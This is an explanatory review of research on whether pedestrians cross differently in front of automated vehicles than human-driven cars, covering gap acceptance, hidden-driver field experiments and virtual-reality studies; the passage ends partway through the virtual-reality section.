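# Do Pedestrians Behave Differently Near Automated Vehicles Than Near Human-Driven Cars?

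## The question and how pedestrian behaviour is measured

An automated vehicle (AV) is one that a computer system drives, with or without a person on board. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have studied whether pedestrians behave differently near AVs than near human-driven vehicles (HDVs). They have looked at whether pedestrians step out sooner in front of an AV or hang back, and whether pedestrians have to get out of its way more often. Their results conflict, partly because they measure different things.

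The basic encounter lasts a few seconds. A pedestrian reaches the kerb of a street with no traffic light as a car approaches in the near lane, 30 m away and travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h). She can step out, let the car pass, or slow down at the kerb and watch whether it brakes. Once in the road, she can still hurry, stop or turn back. If the car is an HDV, its driver may ease off, hold speed, or speed up a little to assert priority. If it is an AV, software controls its speed, and the driver's seat may be empty.

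### What pedestrians go by

In *Eye Contact Between Pedestrians and Drivers*, AlAdawy, Glazer and colleagues (2019) surveyed 357 people online. Two thirds said they try to make eye contact with the driver at a crossing without lights, and 79% believed that pedestrians can see through a windscreen well enough to do so. The researchers then showed each person twelve photographs of one car, taken from 5 to 30 m away, and asked some whether there was a driver in the seat and others where the driver was looking. "I can't see" made up about 90% of the answers about the driver's presence at 25 m and 91% of the answers about the driver's gaze at 15 m. After the photographs, the share who believed that pedestrians can see well enough through a windscreen to make eye contact fell to 53%.

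People see less clearly in a photograph on a home computer than on the street, so the real distances may be somewhat longer, but they would have to be much longer to matter. A car at 36 km/h covers 15 m in 1.5 seconds, and by the time it is that close, the pedestrian has usually either gone or decided to wait.

For *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic* (Lee, Madigan and colleagues, 2021), roadside observers recorded 701 encounters between a pedestrian and a vehicle at six crossing places without traffic lights in Leeds, Athens and Munich. Fewer than 1% of the vehicles sounded a horn or flashed their lights, and about 4% of drivers and 6% of pedestrians made a hand gesture. But 89% of pedestrians turned towards the approaching vehicle. The team also planned to record eye contact, but dropped it after a pilot because the observers could not tell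 when it happened.

Interviewers questioned 144 pedestrians just after they had crossed. The pedestrians tended to cite the vehicle's speed and distance, and 27% mentioned eye contact with the driver. About half of those in Leeds and Athens said they had used no information about the driver. All six locations had a speed limit of around 50 km/h. Lee and colleagues expect more gesturing on slower streets and in deadlocks, when both sides have stopped and one has to go first.

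Researchers disagree about how much eye contact matters between pedestrians and drivers. Dey and Terken (2017), in *Pedestrian interaction with vehicles*, coded video of busy traffic and concluded that eye contact plays no major role and that explicit communication is "rare to non-existent". Rasouli and Tsotsos (2018), in their survey *Autonomous Vehicles that Interact with Pedestrians*, object that the video gave no accurate way of tracking gaze, and they find the older evidence for eye contact stronger. AlAdawy and colleagues partly resolve the disagreement by distinguishing looking in order to see from looking in order to be seen. They cite a field experiment in which more drivers stopped for a pedestrian who looked them in the face than for one who looked above their heads. A pedestrian's stare may well influence a driver even when reflections on the windscreen stop her from seeing him,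 but it can't have this effect when the driver's seat is empty.

Drivers and pedestrians communicate mostly through movement. *Explaining human interactions on the road* (Markkula, Lin and colleagues, 2023) lists several habits that researchers have documented near human-driven vehicles. Drivers who mean to give way brake harder than they need to and stop short of the crossing, which encourages the pedestrian to go. Drivers who mean to go first speed up. Pedestrians often start across before a yielding car has stopped, and they slow down before crossing even when the gap is long enough.

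Terwilliger, Toyoda and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics of Pedestrian Crossing Decisions Based on Vehicle Trajectories*, looked for such signals in recordings from cars in Greater Boston. In 34% of 284 crossings, the driver had slowed so much that the time left before the car's arrival was growing when the pedestrian stepped out. They infer that pedestrians tend to cross only when a car slows in this way, but a third of cases is weak support for "only", and the recordings include no one who decided against crossing. Their finding about speed is more useful for comparing vehicles. People left themselves less time in front of cars travelling at 20 to 30 mph than in front of cars travelling at 10 to 20 mph. In an online test, 66 participants judged when a car that had vanished from the screen would have arrived, and they overestimated the time for a fast car. A three-second gap also covers more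 road when the car is faster, and Rasouli and Tsotsos report that pedestrians rely on distance more than on time. If AVs and HDVs approach at different speeds, pedestrians will treat them differently for that reason alone.

### The measures

Gap acceptance is the decision to cross in front of an approaching vehicle, given the time or distance before it arrives. In the example, the gap is 30 m, or 30 / 10 = 3.0 s. A person's critical gap is the shortest gap they will accept. Researchers can't observe it directly, but if a pedestrian lets a gap of 2.5 s go by and takes one of 4 s, they can infer that her critical gap lies between the two.

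The pedestrian in the example crosses a 3.5 m lane in 2.5 s at 1.4 m/s. A 3.0 s gap would leave her half a second to spare, but most people would refuse it. Rasouli and Tsotsos put the usual range at 3 to 7 s: people seldom cross when the gap is shorter than 3 s and very probably cross when it is longer than 7 s. Terwilliger and colleagues cite an American field study in which, by their account, 85% of accepted gaps were between 5.3 and 9.4 s. Engineers also allow more than the walking time. The National Academies' *Guide to Pedestrian Analysis* (2022) divides the length of the crossing by the walking speed and adds 3.0 s for starting up and getting clear. At its default speed of 3.5 feet per second (1.07 m/s), the example requires a gap of 3.5 / 1.07 + 3.0 = 6.3 s, in which a car at 10 m/s travels 63 m. This is a planning figure and does not replace observing which gaps people accept.

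Two further measures describe how close an encounter came to a collision. Post-encroachment time (PET) is the time between one road user leaving a spot and the other reaching it. Suppose the pedestrian steps out at once and the car holds its speed. She leaves the lane after 2.5 s and the car reaches her crossing point after 3.0 s, so the PET is 0.5 s.

Time-to-collision (TTC) is the time until two road users would collide if both kept moving as they are. In that same crossing TTC has no value, because the two would miss each other. Now let her dither for a second before she steps out. The car is 20 m away and will arrive in 2.0 s, and she still needs 2.5 s. If the whole lane counts as the car's path, the two are on a collision course with a TTC of 2.0 s. (Many papers also write TTC for the plain time to arrival, the time before the car reaches the crossing point whether or not anyone is in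 the way. Gap-acceptance studies mostly mean that.)

Either the pedestrian or the car now has to make an evasive manoeuvre, a change of speed or direction to avoid a collision. She can speed up to 2 m/s, which gets her across in 1.75 s, a quarter of a second before the car passes behind her. She can also step back. Or the car can brake. Steady braking of 1.6 m/s² delays it just long enough for her to clear the lane, and 2.5 m/s² stops it at her path. In *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations*, Wang, Ebel and colleagues (2026) list aborted crossings, running forward and stepping back among the behaviours that field studies have established.

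Researchers use surrogate safety measures such as TTC and PET because collisions are too rare to count in most studies. *Surrogate Safety Measures from Traffic Simulation Models*, a project sponsored by the US Federal Highway Administration, uses the conflict as its basic unit and defines it as an encounter in which one vehicle must take evasive action to avoid a collision. That definition was for two vehicles, but it also applies fairly easily to a vehicle and a pedestrian.

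TTC has a value at every instant of an encounter, while PET has a single value for the whole event, according to a National Academies report on tracking traffic by video. The report simulates a car turning left in front of an oncoming one. The oncoming driver brakes, the cars miss, and PET is 0.363 s, but the PET value doesn't show that braking prevented a crash. Similarly, a PET of half a second can occur when a pedestrian boldly crosses in front of a car that keeps a steady speed, or when an alert driver reacts to a careless pedestrian. The report also added errors to the simulated positions. Once the errors reached about half a metre, the near-crash figures were of little use, and the report recommends keeping errors to around 20 cm. Studies that take pedestrians' positions from cameras or lidar need that accuracy before a difference of a few tenths of a second is meaningful.

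### Four things that can differ

Put an AV in place of the HDV and up to four things change.

The most basic difference is how the AV drives. It may approach more slowly, brake earlier, or follow traffic rules more strictly than the drivers around it. A car 30 m away reaches the pedestrian in 3.75 s at 8 m/s, compared with 3 s at 10 m/s, so more people will cross in front of the slower car, including people who don't know it is an AV.

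An AV may also look different from a human-driven car. It may have visible cameras and lidar units (which measure distance with laser light), usually on the roof, and these may let pedestrians recognise it as an AV. It may also have a company's livery, an unusual body shape, or an external display that shows pedestrians its state or intention through lights, text or symbols.

An automated car may also carry an attentive person with their hands off the wheel, a passenger reading in the back, or nobody at all. Judging by the windscreen photographs, few pedestrians will notice the difference at 30 m, but more will at 5 m or when the car has stopped.

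Another factor is what the pedestrian believes about the vehicle. She may think that AVs always stop or that they fail to detect people, or she may have no opinion because she took the vehicle for an ordinary car. The car's appearance and empty driver's seat can prompt such a belief, but its content comes from news stories and her earlier encounters.

Comparing AVs with HDVs on a real street combines all four differences. If the aim is to measure the effect of belief, the AV's slower approach is a confound, meaning a factor other than the one under study that differs between the two groups and could itself produce the result. Location is also a confound. At the Munich zebra crossing that Lee and colleagues watched, about three quarters of vehicles slowed for the pedestrian, but none of the 25 vehicles did at an unmarked spot where people crossed in the same city.

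### Bolder or more cautious

Two predictions about belief have shaped this research, and they point in opposite directions.

In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018), Adam Millard-Ball argued that pedestrians will grow bolder around automated vehicles (AVs). He compares every crossing without lights to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. The pedestrian has far more to lose, and the driver might be drunk or looking at a phone, so the pedestrian gives way, often even when she has the right of way. An AV will not be drunk or distracted, and it will follow the law. In his summary, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), pedestrians can therefore cross "with impunity", provided the car has room to brake.

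Suppose a pedestrian loses 10 s by waiting for a car to pass, and she considers a collision as bad as losing 1,000,000 s. These numbers are invented for illustration. She thinks there is a probability *p* that the car will fail to stop if she steps out. Stepping out is the better choice when *p* × 1,000,000 is less than 10, that is, when *p* is below 1 in 100,000.

| Vehicle | Her estimate of *p* | Expected cost of stepping out | Cost of waiting | Better choice |
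|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDV | 1 in 10,000 | 100 s | 10 s | Wait |
| AV | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 s | 10 s | Step out |

Her walking speed, the gap and the car's movement are the same in both rows. Only her estimate has changed, and that changes her decision. The condition about braking room matters, though. From 10 m/s, a car needs to brake at 1.7 m/s² to stop within 30 m, which is gentle. To stop within 5 m it needs 10 m/s², which is more than tyres on a dry road can usually manage, so the car usually couldn't stop in time even if its software tried to.

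A vehicle that always yields poses no threat, so people learn to push in front of it, and it stops for each of them in turn. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) tests a possible solution. Its model divides the approach into squares and turns, and on each turn the pedestrian and the vehicle each choose to go slow or fast. Working backwards from the crossing point gives each side's best strategy, which is to become more likely to yield as the two get closer, but never certain to. With the invented prices above, waiting would be the pedestrian's better choice if the car failed to yield slightly more often than once in 100,000 times.

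Soni and Fox tried the method with 27 people, who each crossed 20 times in front of a real AV with a researcher on board. For safety the vehicle moved at 0.2 m/s, and the pedestrians had to take tiny steps to match. Printed instructions told them that the vehicle would sometimes try to pass in front. Pedestrians went first in 57% of the contested cases. The model fitted their behaviour best when it treated a collision as equivalent to losing only 3 s, whereas one would expect a real collision to be equivalent to losing millions of seconds. Soni and Fox suspect that people were avoiding an invasion of their personal space as much as an impact. The researcher on board also held a switch that cut the motors, and used it three times. Each time, the participant admitted testing the switch on purpose and said that they would have been less aggressive without it. This fits Millard-Ball's mechanism,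 but it is only three incidents at very low speed, and nobody tested the same people with a human driver.

The argument also depends on pedestrians knowing which cars are AVs, as Millard-Ball acknowledges. According to The Drive's *Pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell*, he expects AVs to arrive gradually among ordinary cars, and people who cannot tell them apart may wait until they are sure the car has detected them.

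The opposing prediction is that people will grow more cautious because they cannot read the car's intentions. Rasouli and Tsotsos favour this view. They cite research in which pedestrians felt uncomfortable without communication, and a League of American Bicyclists survey in which the lack of eye contact was among the main reasons for feeling at risk near AVs. They also describe a hidden-driver study, in which a person secretly drives a car that appears to drive itself. Everyone crossed when the apparent driver made eye contact, but 60% did not when he was reading a newspaper or was absent. AlAdawy and colleagues, describing the same work, say that many participants "indicated they would not cross", which is a weaker finding because people do not always do what they say they will.

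This prediction is weakened by its reliance on cues that pedestrians seldom use when deciding whether to cross. If few pedestrians can see a driver at 30 m, the driver's absence should affect few of them at that distance. The prediction is more plausible at close range, where a car has slowed or stopped and the pedestrian wants to know whether it is about to move off. Unfamiliar driving could also make a car's behaviour hard to interpret, whether or not someone is in the driver's seat. Rasouli and Tsotsos mention work in which abrupt acceleration and short stopping distances made an AV seem erratic to pedestrians.

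The same calculation yields both predictions. If a pedestrian believes that an AV fails to detect one person in 1,000, her expected loss is 1,000 s from stepping out and 10 s from waiting. She therefore stays on the kerb, and for longer than she would in front of an HDV. The two sides disagree about what people think of AVs, which can vary between cities and change as people get used to the cars.

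Some measures distinguish the two predictions better than others. The critical gap should be lower near AVs if pedestrians are bolder there, because they would accept shorter gaps, and higher if they are more cautious. Evasive manoeuvres are harder to interpret. Someone who trusts the car and steps into a gap of 2 s may have to run, and someone who distrusts it may start across and then step back. Both count as evasive manoeuvres, so more of them near AVs fits either prediction unless the researcher also records the type of manoeuvre and the length of the gap.

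## Field experiments with staged encounters

Researchers who stage an encounter can change one or two of the features that distinguish an AV from an HDV and try to keep the rest the same. Most have used a hidden driver in a car whose driver's seat looks empty or holds someone who is plainly not driving. The first teams had little choice, because in 2015 California still required a human operator in the driver's seat of every automated test car.

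### How to hide a driver

For *Ghost Driver* (2016), Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues dressed a driver as a car seat, an idea they took from a YouTube prank. They shaped the seat from wire mesh and papier-mâché, pulled an ordinary seat cover over it, and used only see-through black fabric around the head. The driver wore black clothes and gloves, put his arms through openings in the costume and held the bottom of the steering wheel, where nobody outside could see his hands. He practised the route without the costume, then with it, before driving among pedestrians.

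The other approach keeps someone visible in the driver's seat while another person controls the car. For *Communicating Intent of Automated Vehicles to Pedestrians* (2018), Habibovic, Malmsten Lundgren and colleagues used a right-hand-drive Volvo in Gothenburg, hid its steering wheel and fitted a dummy wheel on the left, where Swedes expect the driver to sit. The person at the dummy wheel could look attentive or read a newspaper while the person on the right drove. A pedestrian looking through the side window could discover the trick, so the researchers had to arrange encounters in which nobody faced the car as it passed. For *Interaction between pedestrians and automated vehicles* (2018), Rodríguez Palmeiro, Van der Kint and colleagues had the passenger drive a Toyota Prius in Delft with a joystick connected to a laptop. The "driver" could take over in an emergency, but never had to.

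In hidden-driver studies, a person still chooses the speed and when to brake. Rothenbücher and colleagues looked for a standard AV driving style for their driver to copy, but found only anecdotes, such as that AVs drive slowly. These studies can therefore show how people respond to the look of an AV and to the belief that a computer is driving, but not how they respond to the way AVs actually drive, unless the hidden driver imitates it well.

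Staged encounters also depend on people believing that the car is driving itself, so researchers ask them afterwards. The Stanford interviewers first asked people to describe what had happened at the crossing, and only later asked whether the car had been moving on its own, to avoid suggesting the answer. Of 30 people, 24 had noticed that there was no driver and 26 thought the car was driving itself. All 33 participants in Gothenburg believed they had met an AV. In Delft, only 9 of the 20 people whose answers were audible thought the car had driven itself at any time, while 9 thought a person had driven it throughout and 2 were unsure. The master's thesis behind the Delft experiment, Rodríguez Palmeiro's *Interaction between pedestrians and Wizard of Oz automated vehicles* (2017), had reported that a majority believed the car was driving itself.

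The Delft researchers had not mentioned AVs beforehand, and someone always sat in the driver's seat, whereas the Stanford car's was empty. That probably explains much of the gap, because Li, Currano and colleagues (2020), in *On-Road and Online Studies to Investigate Beliefs and Behaviors*, found in an online test that noticing the missing driver was the only significant predictor of believing the car was automated. The 101 participants watched videos of a hidden-driver car, and fewer of them believed it was automated than did people who met one on the street.

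### The empty car at Stanford

Rothenbücher and colleagues ran their study on the Stanford campus over three days in winter 2015. Their Volkswagen e-Golf had a lidar unit and cameras on the roof, radars on the front, and stickers reading "Stanford Autonomous Car" on the bonnet and doors. It waited near the exit of a car park, where cars must stop for people on the pavement. When someone approached, a coordinator radioed the driver, who set off to arrive just as the person was about to cross. The team filmed 49 people there and 18 more at a traffic circle, where they mainly watched cyclists. None of these people had signed up beforehand, and interviewers explained the study afterwards to those who would stop.

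On the first day the driver was careful. On the second he approached faster, stopped later, and then let the car move briefly just as the pedestrian was about to cross, to imitate a system with unreliable pedestrian detection. Even so, only two of the 67 people clearly avoided passing in front of the car. Both did so on the second day, looking for a driver before walking around the car. Some others slowed or stopped when the car moved again. One pedestrian was annoyed, but told the interviewer that a human driver would have made them angrier. Of the 22 people who said whether the car had done what they expected, 19 said it had.

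Rothenbücher and colleagues concluded that people mostly keep to their usual habits around a driverless car until it does something odd. That may be right, but the study had no human-driven car for comparison. Two of the 67 people (3%) walked around the driverless car, and a sample of that size is compatible with a true share of up to about 10%. Nobody knows how many would have walked around an ordinary car that stopped late and then jerked forward. The researchers also judged whether crossings were "normal" by watching the films together and looking at people's paths. They didn't time when anyone stepped out, so a pedestrian who hesitated half a second longer than usual would have counted as normal.

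The stickers and roof sensors raise a different problem. They were there to make people notice the car, and they worked. Moore and colleagues (2019), in *The Case for Implicit External Human-Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicles*, who ran a similar car, thought that few people would have noticed the missing driver without such props. So the reaction at Stanford is a reaction to everything at once: the equipment, the label and the empty seat. (Other experiments have varied the sensors on their own.)

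### The same person, both kinds of car

The Delft experiment compared five appearances of the same white Prius. Rodríguez Palmeiro and colleagues recruited 24 people aged 19 to 30 at the university, told them the study concerned pedestrians and vehicles, and had each stand beside a closed road for an hour. Each participant had 20 encounters with the car, in random order, which varied in the car's appearance, whether it came from the left or the right, and whether it stopped or drove on.

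The ethics committees had approved the study on condition that nobody stepped onto the road, so participants signalled their crossing decisions from the pavement. They stood with their backs to the road until the car was 70 m away, then turned and walked to the kerb. They took one step forward at the first moment they would have crossed and one step back at the last. The critical gap, in seconds, was the car's distance when they stepped back divided by its speed at that instant. After each encounter, they rated their stress from 0 to 10.

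The signs were white panels reading "self-driving", either on the roof or on the bonnet and the door. The figures below are averages of the approaches from the left and from the right, and the distances come from GPS.

| Appearance | Who drove | Distance at step back | Speed at step back | Critical gap | Stress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive driver, no sign | Driver, by hand | 25.8 m | 16.1 km/h | 5.6 s | 2.8 |
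| Attentive "driver", no sign | Passenger, by joystick | 23.1 m | 11.6 km/h | 7.4 s | 2.4 |
| "Driver" reading a newspaper, no sign | Passenger, by joystick | 23.8 m | 11.9 km/h | 7.3 s | 2.8 |
| Inattentive "driver", sign on bonnet and door | Passenger, by joystick | 23.5 m | 11.9 km/h | 7.6 s | 2.8 |
| Inattentive "driver", sign on roof | Passenger, by joystick | 23.9 m | 12.3 km/h | 7.1 s | 2.5 |

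The time gap people wanted was about 1.7 s longer for the three apparent AVs in the bottom rows than for the ordinary car in the first row because the apparent AVs were driven with a joystick. Changing speed with the joystick was hard, so the car approached more slowly than when someone drove it normally. People stepped back at roughly the same distance either way, and a slower car takes longer to cover 24 m. This is what one would expect if pedestrians rely more on distance than on time, as Rasouli and Tsotsos report.

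The team suspected that the joystick would cause problems, so they included the second row, an apparently ordinary car that the passenger secretly drove. Compared with that car, neither the newspaper nor the signs made a significant difference to distance, time or stress. This is the experiment's unconfounded result, because all four rows being compared used the joystick.

Participants nevertheless thought the car's appearance had affected them. Twenty of the 24 noticed the signs, and 14 of those said the signs had influenced their decision. Seven said they had felt less safe, more doubtful or more careful, while three took the signs to mean that the car would stop. Of the 20 who noticed the newspaper, 19 said it had influenced them, mostly towards caution. One man said he had let the car come closer because he took it for an automated car that would always yield. His is the only account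 that clearly matches Millard-Ball's prediction. Since others reported more caution, some effects may have cancelled out.

People may also have overstated the influence of the newspaper and the signs when a questionnaire asked about it directly. After each encounter, an interviewer had asked an open question about what made them step back. Of the 736 reasons they gave, 240 were the car's speed and 204 were its distance. The newspaper accounted for 33 of the 141 reasons given in encounters with a newspaper, and the signs accounted for 37 of the 306 given in encounters with a sign.

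### What the Delft null result can rule out

With only 24 people, a finding of "no significant difference" is compatible with a wide range of real differences as well as with none. From the left, the average critical gap was 7.55 s for the newspaper reader and 7.37 s for the attentive joystick car, a difference of 0.18 s. Individual gaps had a standard deviation of about 1.5 s in each condition. If one person's gaps in the two conditions have a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of the difference is also about 1.5 s, and its standard error is 1.5 / √24 = 0.3 s. The 95% interval is then about 0.18 ± 0.6 s, or −0.4 to +0.8 s. From the right, where the measured difference was −0.43 s, the same calculation gives −1.0 to +0.2 s.

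The experiment makes it unlikely that a newspaper behind the windscreen shifts the average critical gap by much more than a second, but it can't rule out a shift of half a second. Even that would matter on a street, because a car at 10 m/s covers 5 m in half a second.

The low rate of belief widens the range further. If only about half the participants thought the car ever drove itself, and only they could react to that belief, then an effect of a full second among believers would show up as about half a second in the average. The experiment would probably have missed it. It says even less about somebody who is certain that a car is automated. (A newspaper can of course affect people who believe a human is driving. They would see a dangerously distracted driver.)

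The team measured each distance from both roadside video and GPS. The GPS distances were several metres longer on average, although the two methods agreed closely on which participants kept longer gaps. An error that is the same for every vehicle appearance doesn't bias the comparison, but it makes the exact distances less reliable.

### Feeling unsafe close to the car

Habibovic and colleagues found a much clearer effect in Gothenburg, using ratings and close-range encounters. In their main experiment, 24 adults in a parking garage each walked out from behind the corner of a wall, crossed the lane to a parking meter and came back, deciding for themselves when it was safe. The car either approached at about 12 km/h and stopped about 3 m from the corner, was already standing there, or drove past before they reached the lane. In some encounters, the person in the left-hand seat seemed to drive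 and sought eye contact. In others, the person there read a newspaper, and in some of these the car had an external display, a light strip at the top of the windscreen. The strip lit up in the middle to show that the car was in automated mode, spread outwards when it was about to yield, and shrank again before it moved off.

After nine practice encounters, the participants rated eight more from 1 (unsafe) to 5 (safe). When the car was approaching, the median rating was 5 if the driver was attentive and 3 if the driver was reading a newspaper, which made the car appear automated. When the car was stationary, the medians were 5 and 4. Adding the light strip raised the apparent AV's median to 5 in both situations, the same as the conventional car's. The differences were not significant when the car had already gone past. The researchers used a statistical test meant for separate groups, although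 the same people gave all the ratings, but the difference for the approaching car is so large that a paired test would very likely also find it significant.

Distance may explain the difference from Delft. In Delft, people decided whether to cross when the car was over 20 m away, where they could judge mostly from its speed and distance. In the garage, they stood a few metres from a car that might start moving, and several said they had looked to the driver to find out whether it would. One participant "waited until I made sure it had completely stopped." Habibovic and colleagues didn't time the crossings, so it is unclear how many others also waited longer.

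Their result also comes from comparing a rather extreme pair of drivers, one who sought eye contact and one with a newspaper in front of them, and a distracted human driver would make people uneasy too. Before the rated encounters, the experimenter had told everyone that the car was sometimes in automated mode and had explained the light strip, so it is hard to tell how a passer-by would react to it unprompted. In a smaller experiment beside a road at Chalmers University of Technology, nine people imagined standing at a zebra crossing. One would have started to cross before the apparent AV stopped, compared with three when the light strip was on, but a difference of two people out of nine is no evidence either way.

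Rasouli and Tsotsos report that 60% of participants did not cross when the apparent driver was reading or absent. This figure appears to come from an earlier Gothenburg study, which had 13 participants according to Rodríguez Palmeiro and colleagues, so it would represent about eight people.

### Knowing that it is a study

People who have signed up for an experiment and just watched the same Prius pass a dozen times may not behave as they would on their way to work. Several Delft participants said they knew that they didn't have to cross and that there was no real danger. On average, the Delft participants rated the realism of the set-up at 6.4 out of 10.

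This matters most when a study finds no difference between AVs and human-driven cars. Both predictions about AVs depend on the risk of a collision, so a pedestrian who is never going to step into the road should respond similarly to both kinds of car, whether or not she trusts AVs. Recruited participants may also try to help by reacting to a newspaper because it was obviously put there for them to notice. That would make a difference more likely to appear, and might account for some of the influence that people reported in the questionnaire.

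Unannounced encounters like those at Stanford remove both problems, since the pedestrian has somewhere to go and doesn't know that anyone is watching. But the researcher has much less control. Each passer-by usually meets one car once, so nobody serves as their own comparison. People look up at different moments, and some don't look up from their phones at all. Researchers also learn the beliefs only of those who stop to talk (30 of 67 at Stanford), who may be the ones who liked the car. Large, Hallewell and colleagues, in *I, AV*, observed 520 pedestrians around a Nissan Leaf with a hidden driver on the University of Nottingham campus. Only 64 answered the survey, according to Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *Ghost driver reveals what visual cues from autonomous cars may prove most helpful*, so the beliefs of the other 456 are unknown. More than 80% of those who answered thought the car was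 driverless.

*On face value* (Large, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), the later account of the Nottingham work, reports that many pedestrians still relied on the car itself when they crossed, although they wanted AVs to have some explicit signal. The study compared three external displays, ranging from an abstract design to a face with expressive eyes and short messages. The most human-like display drew more and longer glances than the others. Longer glances show that people found the display interesting, but they don't show whether people crossed sooner or later than they would in front of an ordinary car.

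The same caution applies to studies that used the seat costume in other countries. In the Netherlands, Li and colleagues filmed 130 people and found that pedestrians changed their behaviour when they met the hidden-driver car. Groups looked at it for longer than people walking alone did, but looked at a normal car for less time than lone walkers did. Friends pointing out a strange car to each other would produce this pattern, so we can learn little from it about the gaps in traffic that pedestrians accept.

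Currano, Park and colleagues (2018), in *¡Vamos!*, staged encounters with a hidden-driver car in two Mexican cities and coded whether people crossed, by what path, at what pace, and where they looked. The 113 people in Mexico City more often kept their pace and crossed in front of the car, while the 81 in Colima, a smaller city near the coast, more often stopped. Pedestrians in a crowded capital may cross more boldly in front of any vehicle. Testing whether the apparently empty driver's seat mattered would require comparing each city's reaction to the hidden-driver car with its reaction to an ordinary one. Still, the difference between the cities suggests that results from a Californian or Dutch campus may not hold elsewhere.

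### Real crossings and real automation

Some researchers recruit participants but let them cross the road. In Germany, Lau, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *From Visions to Reality*, told participants that a human-driven car was highly automated, and varied whether it yielded early or late and what its light strip showed. Participants started to cross earlier when the strip signalled that the car was yielding than when it was off or showed only that the car was automated. The automation signal alone did not make them start sooner than when the strip was off, but it gave them no new information, because the experimenters had already told them the car was automated.

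*Pedestrian and Passenger Interaction with Autonomous Vehicles* (Izquierdo, Alonso and colleagues, 2023), from the University of Alcalá in Spain, used a car that a computer actually drove. A backup driver hidden behind the sun visor never intervened. The car approached a crosswalk at 30 km/h and braked either from 40 m, at 0.86 m/s², or from 20 m, at 1.73 m/s². The researchers began with a run in which the car didn't stop, so that participants wouldn't assume it always would. Pedestrians felt safest when the car braked gently and had its external display on, and measurements of when they decided to cross showed that the display was effective only with gentle braking. This experiment also had no human-driven car for comparison, so it is better evidence of how an AV should brake than of whether people treat it differently.

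The most recent field results come from Chemnitz, Germany, where researchers from two universities ran studies with an automated shuttle on a campus in July and August 2026. The German science news service idw published their first findings in October in *How Should Automated Vehicles Interact with Pedestrians?* (2026). In one study, the team simulated automated, manual and remotely driven modes and had the shuttle approach at different speeds. The mode did not significantly affect how people experienced the encounter. At higher speeds, people felt slightly less safe and less comfortable but found the encounter more efficient. In another study, the team varied how the shuttle braked and where it stopped, and both substantially affected people's impressions.

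This result seems compatible with the Gothenburg ratings, where a car with a newspaper reader felt much less safe than one with an attentive driver. Habibovic and colleagues changed what the person in the driver's seat was doing, a cue visible to a pedestrian a few metres away. A change of mode that doesn't alter the vehicle's movement gives pedestrians much less information. As in Delft, "no significant influence" does not rule out a small effect, and comfort ratings are a poor guide to the gap someone would accept in front of a real approaching car.

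## Virtual-reality experiments on when pedestrians cross

Researchers had to compromise when they staged encounters on real roads. In Delft, the ethics committees kept participants on the pavement, and the apparent AV approached more slowly than the ordinary car because of the joystick. Virtual reality avoids both problems. A participant in a headset can walk out in front of a moving car, and the software can move that car the same way whether it shows a driver or an empty seat. It can also repeat the encounter a hundred times in random order and log everyone's position ten times a second.

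### What a headset leaves out

Virtual reality removes the physical danger of crossing a street. Nazemi, Rababah and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding Pedestrian Stress on Urban Streets using Electrodermal Activity Monitoring*, used skin sensors to measure sweating, a sign of stress, while people in Toronto crossed a simulated two-lane street. When a car was about to hit someone, the screen went black and a message announced the accident. Stress was clearly higher on the road than on the pavement, so the simulation frightened people a little. But the researchers think participants soon felt safer because they learned that the cars couldn't hurt them.

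Nazemi and colleagues found no significant difference in stress between ordinary cars and AVs. AVs may not frighten people, or virtual cars of any kind may not frighten them for long. As on the Delft pavement, the lack of danger could hide a difference between AVs and HDVs.

Direct comparisons of virtual and real crossings give mixed results. In *Demonstration of virtual reality simulation as a tool* (2023), crossing speeds at a real site and in its virtual copy did not differ. In *Behavioural gap assessment of human-vehicle interaction in real and virtual reality-based scenarios* (2024), 18 people were more cautious around an automated vehicle at a virtual copy of a crosswalk than at the real one. If a headset makes people slightly too cautious around every car, a comparison of automated and human-driven cars within the same simulation can still be valid.

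*Analysis and Prediction of Pedestrian Crosswalk Behavior during Automated Vehicle Interactions* (Jayaraman, Tilbury and colleagues, 2020) compared 540 crossings by 30 people in front of virtual AVs with published field data on HDVs. The accepted gaps had a similar distribution, and people crossed at 1.68 m/s, against 1.58 m/s in the field. The researchers took this as a sign that people treat the two kinds of vehicle alike. But the comparison can't separate the effect of automation from the effect of virtual reality. If the headset made people more cautious and the AVs made them bolder, the two effects could have cancelled out. The participants also earned a bonus for crossing quickly and keeping their distance from the cars, unlike the pedestrians in the field.

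### An empty seat and nothing else changed

Nuñez Velasco, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Interactions with Automated Vehicles*, came closest to the ideal comparison. They had 20 people in Leeds stand beside a virtual one-way street while two cars approached at 30 km/h. Participants could cross after the first car passed, with a gap of 3.5 or 5.5 s before the second. The second car had an attentive driver, a driver looking at his phone, or nobody in it, and it stopped for the pedestrian half the time. Each person did 108 trials.

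People crossed in 85% of trials with the attentive driver, 86% with the distracted one and 85% with the empty seat. After the researchers allowed for other factors, the distracted driver delayed people by 0.07 s, during which the car travels about 0.6 m. The empty seat made no significant difference.

Participants could easily have noticed the driver. The researchers had removed the windows from the virtual cars so that reflections couldn't hide him, and in a final test people could tell whether the seat was occupied from an average of 34 m away. AlAdawy and colleagues' photographs suggest that people can't do this from so far away on a street. Participants also said they felt safest with the attentive driver and least safe with the distracted one. As in Gothenburg, the person in the seat affected how safe people felt, but in this experiment it barely affected when they walked.

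Twelve of the 20 participants thought they were dealing with AVs, and they started to cross 0.24 s later than the other eight. Nuñez Velasco and colleagues report this difference as highly significant, but they in effect counted every trial as separate evidence. Because the comparison was between 12 people and eight others, a few habitually slow starters among the 12 could account for the difference. The comparison between drivers doesn't have this weakness, because each person met all three cars and a slow starter was slow with all of them.

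If the 0.24 s delay is real, caution doesn't always make people safer. A pedestrian who starts crossing the same gap 0.24 s later reaches the far side with 0.24 s less to spare, unless she walks faster.

### Longer waits before AVs

Kalatian and Farooq (2020), in *Decoding pedestrian and automated vehicle interactions using immersive virtual reality*, tested 180 people in the Toronto area, including schoolchildren. The virtual traffic was all human-driven, all automated or mixed, with speed limits from 30 to 50 km/h. People waited longer before crossing when AVs were on the road.

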